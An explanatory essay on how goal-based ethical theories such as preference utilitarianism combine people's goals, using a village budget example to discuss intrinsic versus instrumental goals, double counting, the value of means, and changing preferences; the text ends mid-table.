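# Combining many people's goals into one ethical prescription

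## What does a goal-based ethical theory combine?

In a goal-based ethical theory, what we ought to do depends on how well our actions fulfil people's goals. The best-known example is preference utilitarianism, in which an action is right if it satisfies preferences, on balance, at least as well as anything else the agent could have done. Welfare economists reason similarly when they judge a tax or a dam by how far it gives the people affected what they want.

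Goal-based theories are forms of consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes. Singer, in *Practical Ethics* (2011), says consequentialists start with goals instead of moral rules and ask how far an action furthers them. It would be terrible for someone hiding a Jewish family from the Gestapo to follow a rule against lying, whereas a consequentialist can consider what the lie will do. Classical utilitarians apply the same goal, the greatest net happiness, to everyone. Preference utilitarians use the goals of the people concerned. If a woman cares more about finishing her book than about being happy, they count finishing it as what matters for her, even if writing it makes her miserable.

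A goal-based ethical theory needs each person's goals as input and a rule that combines them into one ranking of outcomes for the group. Economists call this combining step aggregation.

### Goals, fulfilment and utility

A goal is a state of affairs that a person wants. "Desire", "aim" and "preference" mostly mean the same thing, but economists often infer a preference from a choice, so a man who takes an apple when he could have had a banana is said to prefer the apple. The psychologist Jonathan Baron wants to count goals, not choices. In *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, Baron (1996) points out that people often choose badly by their own standards because they lack information or choose inconsistently. Goals are the standards by which a person judges how things turned out, so a choice that conflicts with them suggests a mistake.

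An instrumental goal is one that a person has only because they expect it to help fulfil another goal. Most of us want money for this reason. What is good can have the same structure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008), money is good because it buys things like a latte, which may in turn be good only for the caffeine high. An intrinsic goal is one that a person has for its own sake, as many people want the company of their friends.

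On the standard view, set out in Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), a goal is fulfilled if the wanted state of affairs occurs, whether or not the person feels satisfied. A man who leaves his house to his niece gets what he wanted if she inherits it, although he will never know. Baron takes the fact that people pay lawyers to write their wills as evidence that they have goals for events they will not experience.

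Utility is a number that represents how highly a person ranks an outcome. Someone might give a week by the sea 8, a week in the mountains 5 and a week at home 0. If they only ever chose between certain outcomes, only the order of these numbers would matter. When outcomes are uncertain, the gaps between the numbers matter too, so options are compared by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose hearing a whole concert has utility 10 for a woman, hearing only the second half has 5 and missing it has 0. The bus gets her there on time with probability 0.7 and otherwise breaks down, so that she misses the concert. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Walking is certain to get her there for the second half, so its expected utility is 5, and she should take the bus.

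That calculation doesn't require the concert to be good in any deeper sense. Early statements of the expected-utility principle were phrased in terms of what is good, but in 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey stipulated that by "goods" he meant only the things a person ultimately desires. Heathwood says this use in decision theory partly explains why so many people came to think of welfare itself as getting what one wants.

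### Theories that start from people's goals

Singer's reason for counting everyone's goals, and not just one's own, is that an ethical defence has to address a larger audience than the person who gives it. Macbeth cannot justify murdering Duncan by pointing out that it will make him king, which in Singer's view is not even a weak ethical justification. Utilitarians turn this impartiality into an axiom, "each counts for one and none for more than one", and preference utilitarians apply it to preferences. The axiom forbids giving the mayor's goals extra weight because they are the mayor's, but it does not specify how to measure the size of the mayor's goals against the baker's.

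Singer defended preference utilitarianism for decades, following his Oxford teacher R. M. Hare, but later became less sure of it. In the preface to the 2011 edition, he says he is no longer confident that the view alone can settle whether creating a new being makes up for killing a similar one, or whether a larger population of beings enjoying their lives would be better. In both cases, an action changes who exists, and therefore which goals there are to fulfil. This doubt is serious, but it leaves open how to combine the goals of people who already exist.

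A second route starts from a theory of welfare. According to the desire-fulfilment theory, what is good in itself for a person is the fulfilment of their desires, and fulfilling a stronger desire benefits them more. Heathwood traces the theory's rise among economists. In the early twentieth century, A. C. Pigou still took welfare to consist of states of consciousness and used desires, measured in money, only as an indicator of it. Later economists treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. One of them, John Harsanyi, held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for that person.

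This account of what would benefit a person doesn't settle whether anybody ought to provide it. A goal-based ethical theory must add a duty to promote welfare and an account of overall welfare. The simplest such account is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the agglomerative theory, on which the overall good is the sum of what is good for each person. According to the entry, making this precise would take much more work.

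Even one person's goals have to be combined. A desire theorist can measure how good a life is by summing all the fulfilments and frustrations in it, or by asking which whole life the person most wants to lead. The two methods can give different results, as Heathwood notes, because a person may prefer a life that contains less fulfilment in total. Anyone who adds Ana's welfare to Ben's has already chosen a method for each of them.

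Baron reaches a similar theory by a different argument. He distrusts moral intuitions, and instead asks which moral norms we would have reason to urge on one another if we had no moral commitments yet. We would still want things for ourselves and for others, and the norms that serve these goals tell people to fulfil everyone's goals as best they can. On this account, utility is the achievement of goals, so equality between people, for instance, counts only to the extent that it reduces to the goals of individuals.

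This argument relies heavily on altruism. Suppose that by speaking up you can get one listener to do an extra amount of good, G, for you and for each of N other people. If you are purely selfish, that is worth G to you. If you weigh each other person's good at some fraction A of your own, it is worth G + AGN. With A at one hundredth and N at a thousand, the total is 11G, so even weak altruism can supply most of the motive. Altruism also removes an obstacle to agreement. Self-interest would lead the rich to endorse rules that maximise wealth and the poor to endorse rules that favour the worst off, while people who care about everyone have no such reason to disagree. Baron acknowledges that a full case for utilitarianism would also have to defend expected-utility theory, comparisons between people and equal consideration of them, which make up most of the combining rule.

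*The Life-Goals Framework* (Gloor, 2022) starts from a narrower input, the life goal, which is an objective that someone wants for its own sake and pursues with an "optimizing mindset". Such a person guards the objective against change, pursues it in all parts of life and looks for better ways to achieve it. A doctor who cares a great deal about saving lives, but only inside the hospital, has what Lukas Gloor calls a life plan rather than a life goal. Life goals may concern oneself or other people, and they differ from person to person. Gloor is a moral anti-realist who rejects the idea that there are goals we all ought to have regardless of what we care about. Some life goals are hard to add up. Gloor suggests that success at being the bravest warrior, as Achilles wants, or at being a good parent may be closer to pass or fail than to a score.

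The framework does not by itself require anyone to maximise a total. In *Population ethics without axiology* (2022), Gloor separates a minimal morality, "don't be a jerk", from the ambitious morality of people who want to do the most altruistic thing. He first wrote that, for a fixed population, ambitious morality coincides with something like preference utilitarianism. A commenter objected that an altruist could hold a personal standard on which some experiences have value regardless of what the people having them want. Gloor then claimed only that the two overlap a lot in practice when both the people and their goals are fixed. This weaker claim seems right, since someone can take other people's goals seriously without thinking they should be added up.

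### Two other uses of the name

Goal Theory, by contrast, does not combine different people's goals. Richard Carrier proposed it, and Clarke's doctoral thesis, *Reconsidering the Nature of Moral Reality* (2019), develops and defends it. Under Goal Theory, the right action for an agent is the one that best serves the strongest desire the agent would have if fully rational and sufficiently informed. Moral advice is then like telling someone who wants their car to run well that they ought to change the oil. Clarke accepts that this is a form of egoism and devotes a chapter to objections, including the charge that egoism cannot deal with conflicts of interest. Other people's goals can matter under Goal Theory, but only through what the agent wants.

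The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used "goal-based" in another sense, sorting political theories by what they treat as fundamental (*The Original Position*, 1973). Utilitarianism rests on a goal, such as the general welfare, while Tom Paine's theory of revolution rests on rights and Kant's ethics on duties. A goal in this sense belongs to the theory and need not be anything a citizen wants, so Dworkin can count fascism as goal-based too. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguishes collective goals by the fact that they encourage trade-offs, in which a larger overall benefit is enough to justify giving one person less.

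Preference utilitarianism is goal-based in both senses, since its one social goal is to fulfil people's own goals. It is therefore open to a complaint that Dworkin makes about utilitarianism in general. The theory adds up the effects on separate people and treats a higher total as desirable whether or not any of those people chose it. The result may be an outcome that is nobody's goal, even though the theory combines only people's own goals.

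### A village with one budget

For example, a village can fund only one project, either a clinic, a road or a park. Ana wants only care for her child, which has utility 10 for her. The clinic guarantees that care. The road leads to a distant hospital and gives her a 0.6 chance of getting it, so the road's expected utility for her is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The park does nothing for her. Ben wants only a green place to walk, which has utility 12 for him. The park gives him the full 12, the road 3 and the clinic 0.

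| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Road | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Park | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The park wins, so Ana's child goes without care so that Ben can have his walk, the kind of trade-off Dworkin had in mind. The road comes last, although it is the only project that offers something to both of them. Clarke's Goal Theory would not produce a total. If better information would not change what they want, Ana ought to press for the clinic and Ben for the park, and the theory gives no prescription for the village as a whole.

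Adding the points is meaningful only if a point for Ana is as large as a point for Ben. The result also depends on facts about roads and hospitals. If the road gave Ana more than a 0.9 chance of care, it would score higher than the park. Points are given for care and for green walks, not for buildings. Ana wants the clinic only as a means, and whether a goal like that should earn points of its own needs an argument.

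The total above leaves out a third villager, Chloe, whose only goal is that Ana's goal be fulfilled. She has no interest in clinics or the child apart from what Ana wants, so if Ana wanted the park, Chloe would too.

That omission needs a reason, because Chloe's goal is as real as Ben's. The first problem, then, is which goals to include in the sum. The second is how to combine them, since nothing so far has shown that adding is the right method or that the numbers in Ana's column and Ben's measure the same thing. The last concerns goals like Chloe's. Suppose Ana stopped caring about anything except whether Chloe gets what she wants. Each woman's goal would then refer only to the other's, and the village could not use any fact about clinics, roads or parks to work out how to fulfil either of them.

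## Which of a person's goals should count?

Ana wants care for her child, so she also wants the clinic or, failing that, the road. In the village's table, the care earned points but the clinic and the road did not. Most philosophers who write about desire and welfare would agree with this scoring, because a means seems to do people no good unless it leads to what they wanted it for.

Heathwood gives the example of a skier who wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on a trip she has planned. The snow falls, but she has to cancel the trip, so it is no use to her. If getting the snow she wanted still counted as a benefit, she would be better off than another woman who cancelled the same trip when the slopes were bare, which is hard to believe.

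Timing might explain the skier's case. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, treats a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when what they wanted happens, and someone who cancels her ski trip on Monday has presumably stopped caring about snow by Tuesday. That explanation fails if it snows before she cancels, and it also fails for a traveller who wants to go to Alaska only because he thinks he will see pineapple plantations there. If he spends a day looking before he discovers that there are none, he is where he wants to be for that day, but it still seems wrong to say that he has gained anything by it.

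Counting goals that a person holds only as a means to other goals can make a miserable month look like a good one. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), Heathwood describes a smoker who spends a month craving cigarettes and resisting them, and then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. At every moment of that month he gets what he most wants, which is not to smoke. But he wants this for the sake of his health decades later, and he dies before he can benefit. One way to avoid calling the month good is to give his abstinence no value of its own.

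The standard view is that only intrinsic goals count. Heathwood finds it in Henry Sidgwick and the Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright, and wrote in 2005 that all parties to the debate seemed to accept it, citing Richard Brandt and Derek Parfit. If someone wants to turn on the CD player only to hear the Pixies, hearing the Pixies makes them better off, and turning on the player adds no further benefit.

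The restriction also removes many goals that rest on mistakes. The traveller wanted to go to Alaska because of a false belief about where pineapples grow, so his wish is excluded without anyone having to ask what he would want if he knew more. But the restriction does not exclude every mistaken goal. In another of Heathwood's examples, a man craves a slice of cherry pie for its own sake, unaware that he has become severely allergic to cherries. The standard response is to count only what people would want if they were fully informed, but Heathwood would count the man's actual desire. In his view, eating the pie is good for the man in itself, but the illness that follows outweighs that good because it frustrates so many of his other desires.

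### Counting the road twice

Suppose the village clerk goes door to door, recording what people want and how strongly. Ana wants care for her child, with a strength of 10. She also wants the road, with a strength of 6, because it offers a 0.6 chance of that care. If the clerk enters both, the road's total rises from 9 to 15, which beats the park's 12. But the child's chance of care is still 0.6 and Ben's walk is still worth 3, so the extra points don't reflect anyone getting more of what they ultimately want. If the road is built, there is also a four in ten chance that the child goes without care. Ana would then be in the skier's position, but the second entry would still add 6 points.

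The clerk could try to be fair by entering everybody's means. If each end came with exactly one means, wanted just as strongly as the end itself, every total would double to 20 for the clinic, 18 for the road and 24 for the park, and the park would still win. But some plans have more steps than others. To use the distant hospital, Ana also needs a bus along the road and a neighbour to mind her shop. If the clerk enters these at 6 each, the road gets 30 and comes first just because her journey to the hospital takes more steps.

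The case would be different if Ana also wanted something else from the road. Suppose she loves driving on an open road, and this is worth 4 to her on top of the chance of care. Her utility from the road is then 10, and the village's total is 13. Now the road should beat the park, because it gives Ana a second thing she wants for its own sake.

### Lists of goals and rankings of outcomes

The clerk can count the road twice only by scoring each outcome from a list of goals. Heathwood's 2005 paper sets out such a list for a single life. A person's welfare is the total intensity of their satisfied intrinsic desires minus the total intensity of their frustrated ones. *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (Lukas 2010) uses the same arithmetic but includes every desire, whatever it is for and whatever the reason behind it. Lukas is defending the inclusion of desires about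 remote matters, such as the welfare of people in the 29th century. Taken literally, though, the formula also raises the skier's welfare when her desire for snow is satisfied.

The other method is to ask people to rank whole outcomes. Suppose the skier gives 10 to a trip with good snow, 4 to a trip on bare slopes and 0 to staying at home, whether or not it snows in the mountains. Snow is then worth 6 to her if she travels and nothing if she doesn't. The ranking shows that her wish for snow is instrumental, so nobody has to decide that in advance. If she had ranked staying at home higher when it snowed in the mountains, that would have been evidence that she also wanted snow for its own sake.

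Ana's ranking works the same way. An outcome in which her child gets care has utility 10, whatever made the care possible, and an outcome without care has utility 0. The road counts only for its chance of leading to care. Her wish for the road adds no further utility, so its total stays at 9.

This works only if the descriptions of the outcomes include everything the person cares about. The traveller chooses Alaska over home, but would choose home over Alaska without pineapples. His first choice depends on his belief that Alaska grows pineapples as well as on what he wants. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, gives a similar example in which a passenger who is wrong about the length of a layover may prefer the worse flight. A village that asks its residents to rank a clinic, a road and a park is also asking them to rank means to their goals. It needs to know how they rank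 the possible outcomes, and it has to find out for itself how likely each outcome is.

Ranking whole outcomes easily avoids double counting, but Heathwood favors a list of desires because it allows for self-sacrifice. The philosopher Mark Overvold imagined a father who kills himself, making it look like an accident, so that the life insurance will pay for his four sons to go to college. The father knows what he is giving up and prefers this outcome. If the best life for a person is the one they prefer, his early death is best for him, and he has sacrificed nothing. A list gives the more natural answer that he was worse off, because the longer life he gave up would have contained many more satisfied desires. A person's ranking of whole lives can also change over time, so the same life might be good for them at thirty and bad for them at sixty. Heathwood considers this unintelligible as a verdict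 on the life as a whole.

Lists raise problems even when they contain only intrinsic goals. Parfit imagined an injection that makes someone wake every morning with a strong desire for a drug that is always available and brings neither pleasure nor pain. Each day adds another satisfied desire, but it is hard to see how the injection benefits the person. A list also needs a rule about when to measure the strength of a desire. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, points out that if only the strength at the moment of fulfilment matters, shouting at another driver in a fit of road rage can benefit someone more than finishing a book they have worked on steadily for years. Mariqueo-Russell would use a desire's average strength and also consider how long the person has had it.

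Parfit suggested handling the drug case by asking which whole life the person would prefer, but that method gives the wrong answer for Overvold's father. In 2019 Heathwood paired the drug case with a self-sacrifice case, in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto themselves to save five workers, and called the two a Scylla and Charybdis for desire theories.

The father's case is less of a problem for a goal-based ethical theory than for a theory of welfare. A goal-based theory requires his ranking of the outcomes, but it can leave open whether the one he ranks highest is good for him. Whether his wish for his sons should count alongside the sons' own goals is a separate question. Rankings of whole outcomes therefore seem to be the safer input for combining goals. A theory that uses lists of goals instead must count only intrinsic goals.

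### The father and the report card

Heathwood has come to doubt the restriction because of another father, who badly wants to see A's on his son's report card. The card arrives with straight A's, which seems good for the father. But he may want the A's only as a means, even if he would have to think for a while to say what the end is. If so, it can be good in itself for a person to get something they wanted only as a means.

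Someone who accepts the restriction can reply that the card usually gives the father more than a means. Perhaps he wants his son's success at school for its own sake. He already has that when he opens the envelope, and he learns of it from the grades. He also enjoys reading the card, and most people want enjoyment for itself. Suppose the A's were a clerical error and the boy had failed every subject. The father still sees the A's he wanted to see, but we are much less inclined to say that he has gained anything beyond the pleasure of seeing them. If instead he cares about grades only because they will get his son into a medical school, and that school closes the next day, his case closely resembles the skier's.

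Heathwood instead distinguishes two kinds of wanting, being disposed to act to get something and finding it genuinely appealing. Heathwood thinks that only the second matters for welfare. The A's appealed to the father, so he benefits. Going without cigarettes didn't appeal to the smoker, so his month was a bad one. Unlike the restriction to intrinsic goals, this view also deals with Parfit's drug, provided the addict takes it without any enthusiasm.

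Heathwood expects the two distinctions to coincide most of the time and believes that his is right when they don't, though he says he cannot fully defend that claim in the paper. The skier is a difficult case for the claim. If she watches the forecast with delight while she packs, the snow appeals to her as much as the grades appeal to the father, although she will cancel the next morning. Her delight was presumably worth something, but we can count the enjoyable evening without also counting the snow. In the village, Heathwood's test would count Ana's enthusiasm for the road in addition to the care she hopes to reach by it. For adding up different people's goals, it seems better to count only intrinsic goals and to include enjoyment among them.

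### Are there any instrumental desires?

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, takes the more radical position that instrumental desires do not exist. Pruss (2010), in *Instrumental desire*, reports an argument Murphy gives for this. According to this argument, we attribute desires to people to explain what they do. If someone wants to be healthy and believes that jogging will make them so, that is enough to explain why they jog, and a further desire to jog would add nothing to the explanation.

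Pruss adds an argument involving a mistake much like the clerk's. Suppose a perfectly rational woman wants some end with strength 6 and knows that a certain means is necessary and sufficient for it. She will already be motivated to pursue the means with a strength of at least 6. A separate desire for the means would push the total above 6, and she would then pursue the means harder than the end justifies, which is irrational. Pruss concludes that any instrumental desire she has must be just her desire for the end together with her belief about the means.

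Heath White, replying to Pruss in the comments, denied that a separate desire would have to add anything, since desires are "not well conceived of as mental hydraulic forces". White compared desires to beliefs. Someone may believe the streets are wet because they believe that it rained and that rain wets streets, but we don't usually conclude that they have no separate belief about the streets. This is a good objection to the claim that instrumental desires don't exist, but it gives no reason to award them points. When we count someone's reasons for thinking it rained, we don't include a belief they merely inferred from the rain.

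So the dispute makes little difference to the village. If Murphy is right, Ana has one desire and a belief about roads, so there is no second desire to exclude. If Murphy is wrong, she has two desires, but counting the second repeats the first. In *Theorizing about desire* (2008), Richard Chappell suggests that whether Murphy is right may depend on what we want a theory of desire to do. Someone who is tempted by a plastic apple because they think it's real wants to eat it, in the ordinary sense of the word. But if the theory is meant to identify desires whose fulfilment is good for a person, Chappell thinks this one plainly doesn't qualify.

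The two kinds of goal can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Mariqueo-Russell stays neutral on the restriction partly for this reason, citing the same page of Parfit that Heathwood cites in its favour. In *Flourishing* (2004), Chappell discusses a businessman who longs to be rich, finds success hollow, gives everything away and is content at last as a hermit. Chappell prefers to say that the man really did want success, and that getting it made him notice other desires he had been neglecting. We could instead say that he only wanted money as a means to something else, but if we reclassify every disappointing goal in this way, the claim that people benefit from getting what they want for its own sake becomes impossible to refute.

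### Goals that people work for

The philosopher Simon Keller holds that achieving any goal, however irrational, makes a person's life better in one respect. Portmore (2007) explains in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* that Keller uses "goal" more narrowly than most desire theorists use "desire". A person has a goal only if they intend to bring something about through their own efforts, and they achieve it only if those efforts are part of the reason it happens. A man who starts a company to get rich, goes bankrupt and then inherits millions has not achieved his goal. Keller adds that the more productive effort a person puts into an achievement, the more it benefits them.

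The skier did nothing to make it snow, so she gains nothing on Keller's view either. Suppose instead that she spends a week covering a slope with a snow cannon and then has to cancel her trip. She set out to produce snow and succeeded. Keller's definitions don't exclude goals that someone has only as a means, so his view lets instrumental goals back in, provided that people work for them. This isn't absurd, since many people would be proud of having covered a whole slope in snow.

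Chappell shows how a desire theorist could say much the same without counting things wanted only as means. Most of us probably want our goals to come about through our own efforts. If this further desire has just the right strength, counting it gives the same results as Keller's theory. The snow-maker then benefits because she wanted to succeed for its own sake, and she did. Chappell admits that this may look ad hoc.

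The two accounts differ on anyone who doesn't care at all about succeeding. Heathwood imagines a being that, much like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, plays to win but finds no appeal in winning and doesn't mind losing. On Keller's view, winning would be good for this being, but Heathwood thinks it wouldn't benefit the being at all. If Heathwood is right, Chappell's version is better.

Portmore accepts that achievements can benefit people but thinks the benefit depends on how much someone has given up for a goal, not on effort, because success makes those sacrifices worthwhile. On this view, achieving a means would count for little if it didn't lead to its intended end. If Ana gave up her evenings to campaign for the road so that her child would get care, a finished road that didn't bring care would hardly make up for the lost evenings.

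Keller was writing about what makes a life go well, and his principle would be a strange way to divide a village budget. The village would have to give extra points to whichever project people had worked hardest for, so a year of petitions by Ana could lift the road above the park even though her child's chance of care stayed at 0.6. If she would take pride in getting the road built, the village can count that pride as something she wants for herself, at whatever it is worth to her. Otherwise the road stays at 9, behind both the clinic and the park.

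## How are instrumental and intrinsic goals ranked and maximised?

The road is worth 6 to Ana because it raises her child's chance of care, which is worth 10 to her, from 0 to 0.6. But many means serve more than one end. To find the worth of such a means, take each end in turn, work out how much the means changes the chance of that end, multiply the change by what the end is worth, and add up the results:

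worth of a means = sum, over all the ends it affects, of (chance of the end with the means − chance without it) × worth of the end

Suppose Ana also had two smaller goals: seeing her sister in the city at New Year, worth 5, and sleeping without traffic noise, worth 2. The road raises her chance of seeing her sister from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers her chance of quiet nights from 0.9 to 0.4. The road would then be worth 6 + 0.4 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 7 to her.

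Adding the ends separately like this works only if the worth of each end doesn't depend on the others. If Ana couldn't enjoy her sister's company while the child went without care, the visit would be worth 5 with care and nothing without it. She would then have to rank combinations of ends, and the worth of the road would be her expected utility with the road minus her expected utility without it.

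In the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an ideal decision maker who can give their sister penicillin or withhold it, after which she will live or die. The decision maker assigns utility only to her living or dying, and values the penicillin only for the chance that she lives. Yudkowsky compares terminal and instrumental values to integers and floating-point numbers in a programming language that never converts one into the other.

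### What changes the worth of a means

The economist Carl Menger stated much the same idea without probabilities in *Principles of Economics* (1871). He held that the value of a good is the importance of the satisfactions that we know depend on our having it. The value of a means can therefore change even if the means itself does not.

A change of belief can change the value of an instrumental goal while the intrinsic goal it serves keeps the same value. Suppose care is worth 10 to Ana and the road is worth 6, because she sees a 0.8 chance that a bus will run along it and a 0.75 chance that the hospital will have a free bed, which together give a 0.6 chance of care. If she hears that the bus company has gone bankrupt and she has no other transport, the road's value drops to 0. If she hears instead that the hospital now has beds for everyone, it rises to 8. Yudkowsky's essay gives a longer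 chain, in which someone pockets the car keys to open the car to drive to the supermarket to buy chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, every step loses its instrumental value.

Beliefs can also be wrong. If the hospital closed last week and Ana hasn't heard, she will keep campaigning for a road that can no longer help her. Calculating the road's value from her beliefs explains her campaign, but if the village wants to fulfil her goal, it needs to use the best evidence available.

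A means also loses its worth when nobody needs the end any more. In a passage that the Mises Institute reprints as *The Laws Governing Goods-Character*, Menger imagines that the diseases treated with quinine disappear. The stocks of quinine become useless, and so do the cinchona trees whose bark contains it and the special tools and skills used to peel them. If everyone lost the taste for tobacco, cigars and pipes would also become useless, but tobacco farmers could still grow something else on the land.

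A means can also lose its value when something else already secures the end, even if the end still matters. Once the village has built the clinic, Ana's child is certain to get care, so the road can't raise that chance and is worth nothing to her. If the village had built the road first, the clinic would have raised the chance from 0.6 to 1 and been worth 4. The two projects together are worth 10 to Ana in either order, but the clinic's share of that depends on whether the road is already there.

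Each additional unit of a means may add less value than the last. Suppose each daily bus in winter has an independent 0.5 chance of getting through the snow. One bus gives Ana's child a 0.5 chance of reaching the hospital, two give 0.75 and three give 0.875. If a bed is certain, the first bus is worth 5 to her, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, and no number of buses can be worth more than 10. Other means stop adding value abruptly. If ten tablets cure an infection, the eleventh does nothing. Additional money keeps adding value for longer because money serves many ends.

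Other means are useless separately and valuable together. The road doesn't get Ana to the hospital without a bus, and the bus can't run without a road. With both, her child has a 0.75 chance of getting a bed, which is worth 7.5. Each project adds 7.5 if the other is already there, but if the village credits both with that amount, the total is 15, which is more than the care itself is worth. If it instead considers each project alone, it will reject both. Menger's examples include a baker who has flour, salt and yeast but no water or fuel, and the cotton workers of England and continental Europe in 1862. The American Civil War had cut off their cotton, so mill hands who were still skilled had to ask for public charity. Their labour became useful again when cotton arrived from elsewhere.

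Maximising a means can therefore be a mistake. Suppose that an ambulance driving at 60 km/h gives a patient a 0.5 chance of reaching the hospital in time, and that at 80 km/h the chance is 0.6. At 120 km/h the driver starts to miss bends, and the chance falls to 0.3. Speed helps up to a point, but a driver who simply maximises it will kill people. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney describes a milder case in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review. People who develop air pollution standards have usually concentrated on parts per million of various pollutants. If they had asked the people affected what they cared about, they would have heard about health, visibility and jobs.

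The value of an intrinsic goal doesn't depend on what it leads to. The care counts for 10 even if nothing further comes of it. A substitute for the clinic makes the clinic superfluous because it gives Ana the care, but nothing can make the care itself superfluous in this way. An intrinsic goal may still matter less as more of it is achieved. Ben might value a second park less than the first, but we would have to learn that from Ben, because we couldn't infer it from what parks lead to.

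### Keeney's rule

In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney bases a method for making decisions on the difference between fundamental objectives, which matter to someone in themselves, and means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve the fundamental ones. For an oil company planning a pipeline, following safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents. Fewer accidents mean fewer deaths, less environmental damage and lower repair costs. They also keep the oil flowing, which brings in revenue.

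Keeney's rule is to include only fundamental objectives in the evaluation, because including means objectives too would repeat the village clerk's double counting. Means objectives are still useful for generating ideas. Keeney suggests going through the whole list and asking how to improve on each objective. A planner who considers only deaths may think of fewer ideas than one who also considers welding.

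The formula for the worth of a means can also be used backwards, to work out what price a company implicitly puts on an outcome, even if it has never stated one. Keeney asks whether it is worth $30 million to cut the annual chance of an offshore platform failure from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the money buys one year of lower risk, a company that agrees to pay is treating a failure as at least as bad as losing $30 billion. If it buys thirty years, the figure is about $1 billion.

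Decision theorists generally follow something like Keeney's rule, although they disagree about which preferences are basic. In an essay in Fehige and Wessels's collection *Preferences* (1998), Christoph Lumer notes that they normally calculate a person's utilities from basic preferences only. A theory has to start from some of the things people actually want, or it would lose touch with their interests, but it also has to leave room to criticise some of their wants as mistaken. Different choices of basic preferences lead to very different utilities, and Lumer argues for using only intrinsic preferences.

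A goal that is fundamental in one decision may be only a means in another. In an example from Keeney's 1992 book on the method, an environmental agency could try to reduce carbon monoxide emissions, the concentration of the gas in the air, people's exposure to it or the illness it causes. An office that can only regulate exhaust pipes may sensibly treat lower emissions as its end, but an agency with wider powers should treat them as one of several ways to prevent illness.

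The same could happen to Ana's goal. We have treated care as her end, but suppose she ultimately wants her child to recover, and that this is worth 10. Treatment by the clinic's nurse gives a 0.5 chance of recovery, while treatment by the hospital's surgeon gives 0.9. The clinic is then worth 5 to her and the road 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4, so she should prefer the road. Treating care as the end is harmless only if all care is equally good. Keeney's fundamental objectives are therefore goals that we can safely treat as ends in a particular decision, and they are not always intrinsic.

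### Changing goals to fit the world

Once the village has a table of intrinsic goals, it can look for the project that fulfils them best, but it could also raise the total by changing what people want. If a hypnotist turned Ben's wish for a green place to walk into an equally strong wish for a clinic, the clinic would score 22. If the hypnotist instead got both Ana and Ben to want the village exactly as it is, the total would be 22 even if the village built nothing.

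Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that preference utilitarians can't simply dismiss this. We can better satisfy people's preferences by changing the world or by changing the preferences, and nothing in the theory favours one over the other. If someone wants an apple and has a banana, we could give them an apple or make them want the banana.

Zinke thinks that changing people's preferences is sometimes right. One example is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons can't improve. Her parents should try to interest her in painting, sport or perhaps punk. In another example, a couple planning their honeymoon can afford only one trip and refuse to go separately, but one wants the sea and the other the mountains. A friend who wants both to get what they want has to persuade one of them to prefer the other's choice.

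These examples are persuasive partly because the methods are gentle. The parents show their daughter other things she might like, and she can keep singing if she wants. If they secretly gave her a pill that made her passionate about painting, far fewer people would approve, even though her goals would match the world just as well.

One objection is that people have goals about their own goals. The daughter may want nobody to interfere with her ambition. Zinke replies that we should start with the highest goal, changing that wish before the ambition, so that no higher goal stands in the way. Zinke concedes that this won't work for a wish that also rules out interference with itself, but says that satisfying other preferences could outweigh the loss. This reply is hard to accept, because someone who now wants to go on living does not want anyone to remove that wish, and removing their objection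 first looks like part of the wrong they feared. But to avoid this conclusion, a preference utilitarian has to give present goals some authority over future ones.

Zinke accepts a different objection, based on an imaginary preference adjustment machine. The machine deletes all unfulfilled preferences of the people connected to it, then gives them the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they passionately want it to be even. Connecting everyone would produce the largest possible total of satisfied preferences for the people who exist, so under simple preference utilitarianism we would be obliged to do it. Zinke finds this counterintuitive and suspects that many preference utilitarians would too.

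To avoid the machine, Zinke considers a "Preference Principle", under which we should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. This gives sensible answers about the singer, the honeymoon and the machine, but Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it. The natural reasons for it are that people should choose their own goals, or that changing someone's goals too much threatens who they are. If satisfied preferences are the only moral good, these reasons have no obvious place in the theory. A preference utilitarian could point out that real attempts to change people's goals often fail and cause resentment, which is a good reason to avoid hypnotists but not a machine that works perfectly.

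### The purple tree

The machine's second step creates goals that are already fulfilled. Suppose Ben has never thought about the colour of trees. One night someone paints a tree in a distant forest purple and gives Ben a drug that makes him want there to be a purple tree. He gets no pleasure from this and never goes to see the tree. As with Parfit's daily injection, he gains a fulfilled goal but no obvious benefit.

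In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Fehige argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all, while having a frustrated one is bad. He calls this view antifrustrationism. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his central claim: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." Fehige still supports goal-based ethics. In the preface to their collection, he and Wessels say that morality is in essence all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences.

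As long as everyone's goals stay the same, antifrustrationism doesn't change the village's ranking. Ana's goal and Ben's goal have a combined strength of 22. If we count only how far each project falls short of that, every score drops by 22 and the order stays the same. The two ways of counting give different results when goals appear or disappear. Suppose Ben's new wish for a purple tree has strength 20 and the paint is free.

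| | Counting fulfilment as a gain | Counting only frustration, as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10 | −12 |
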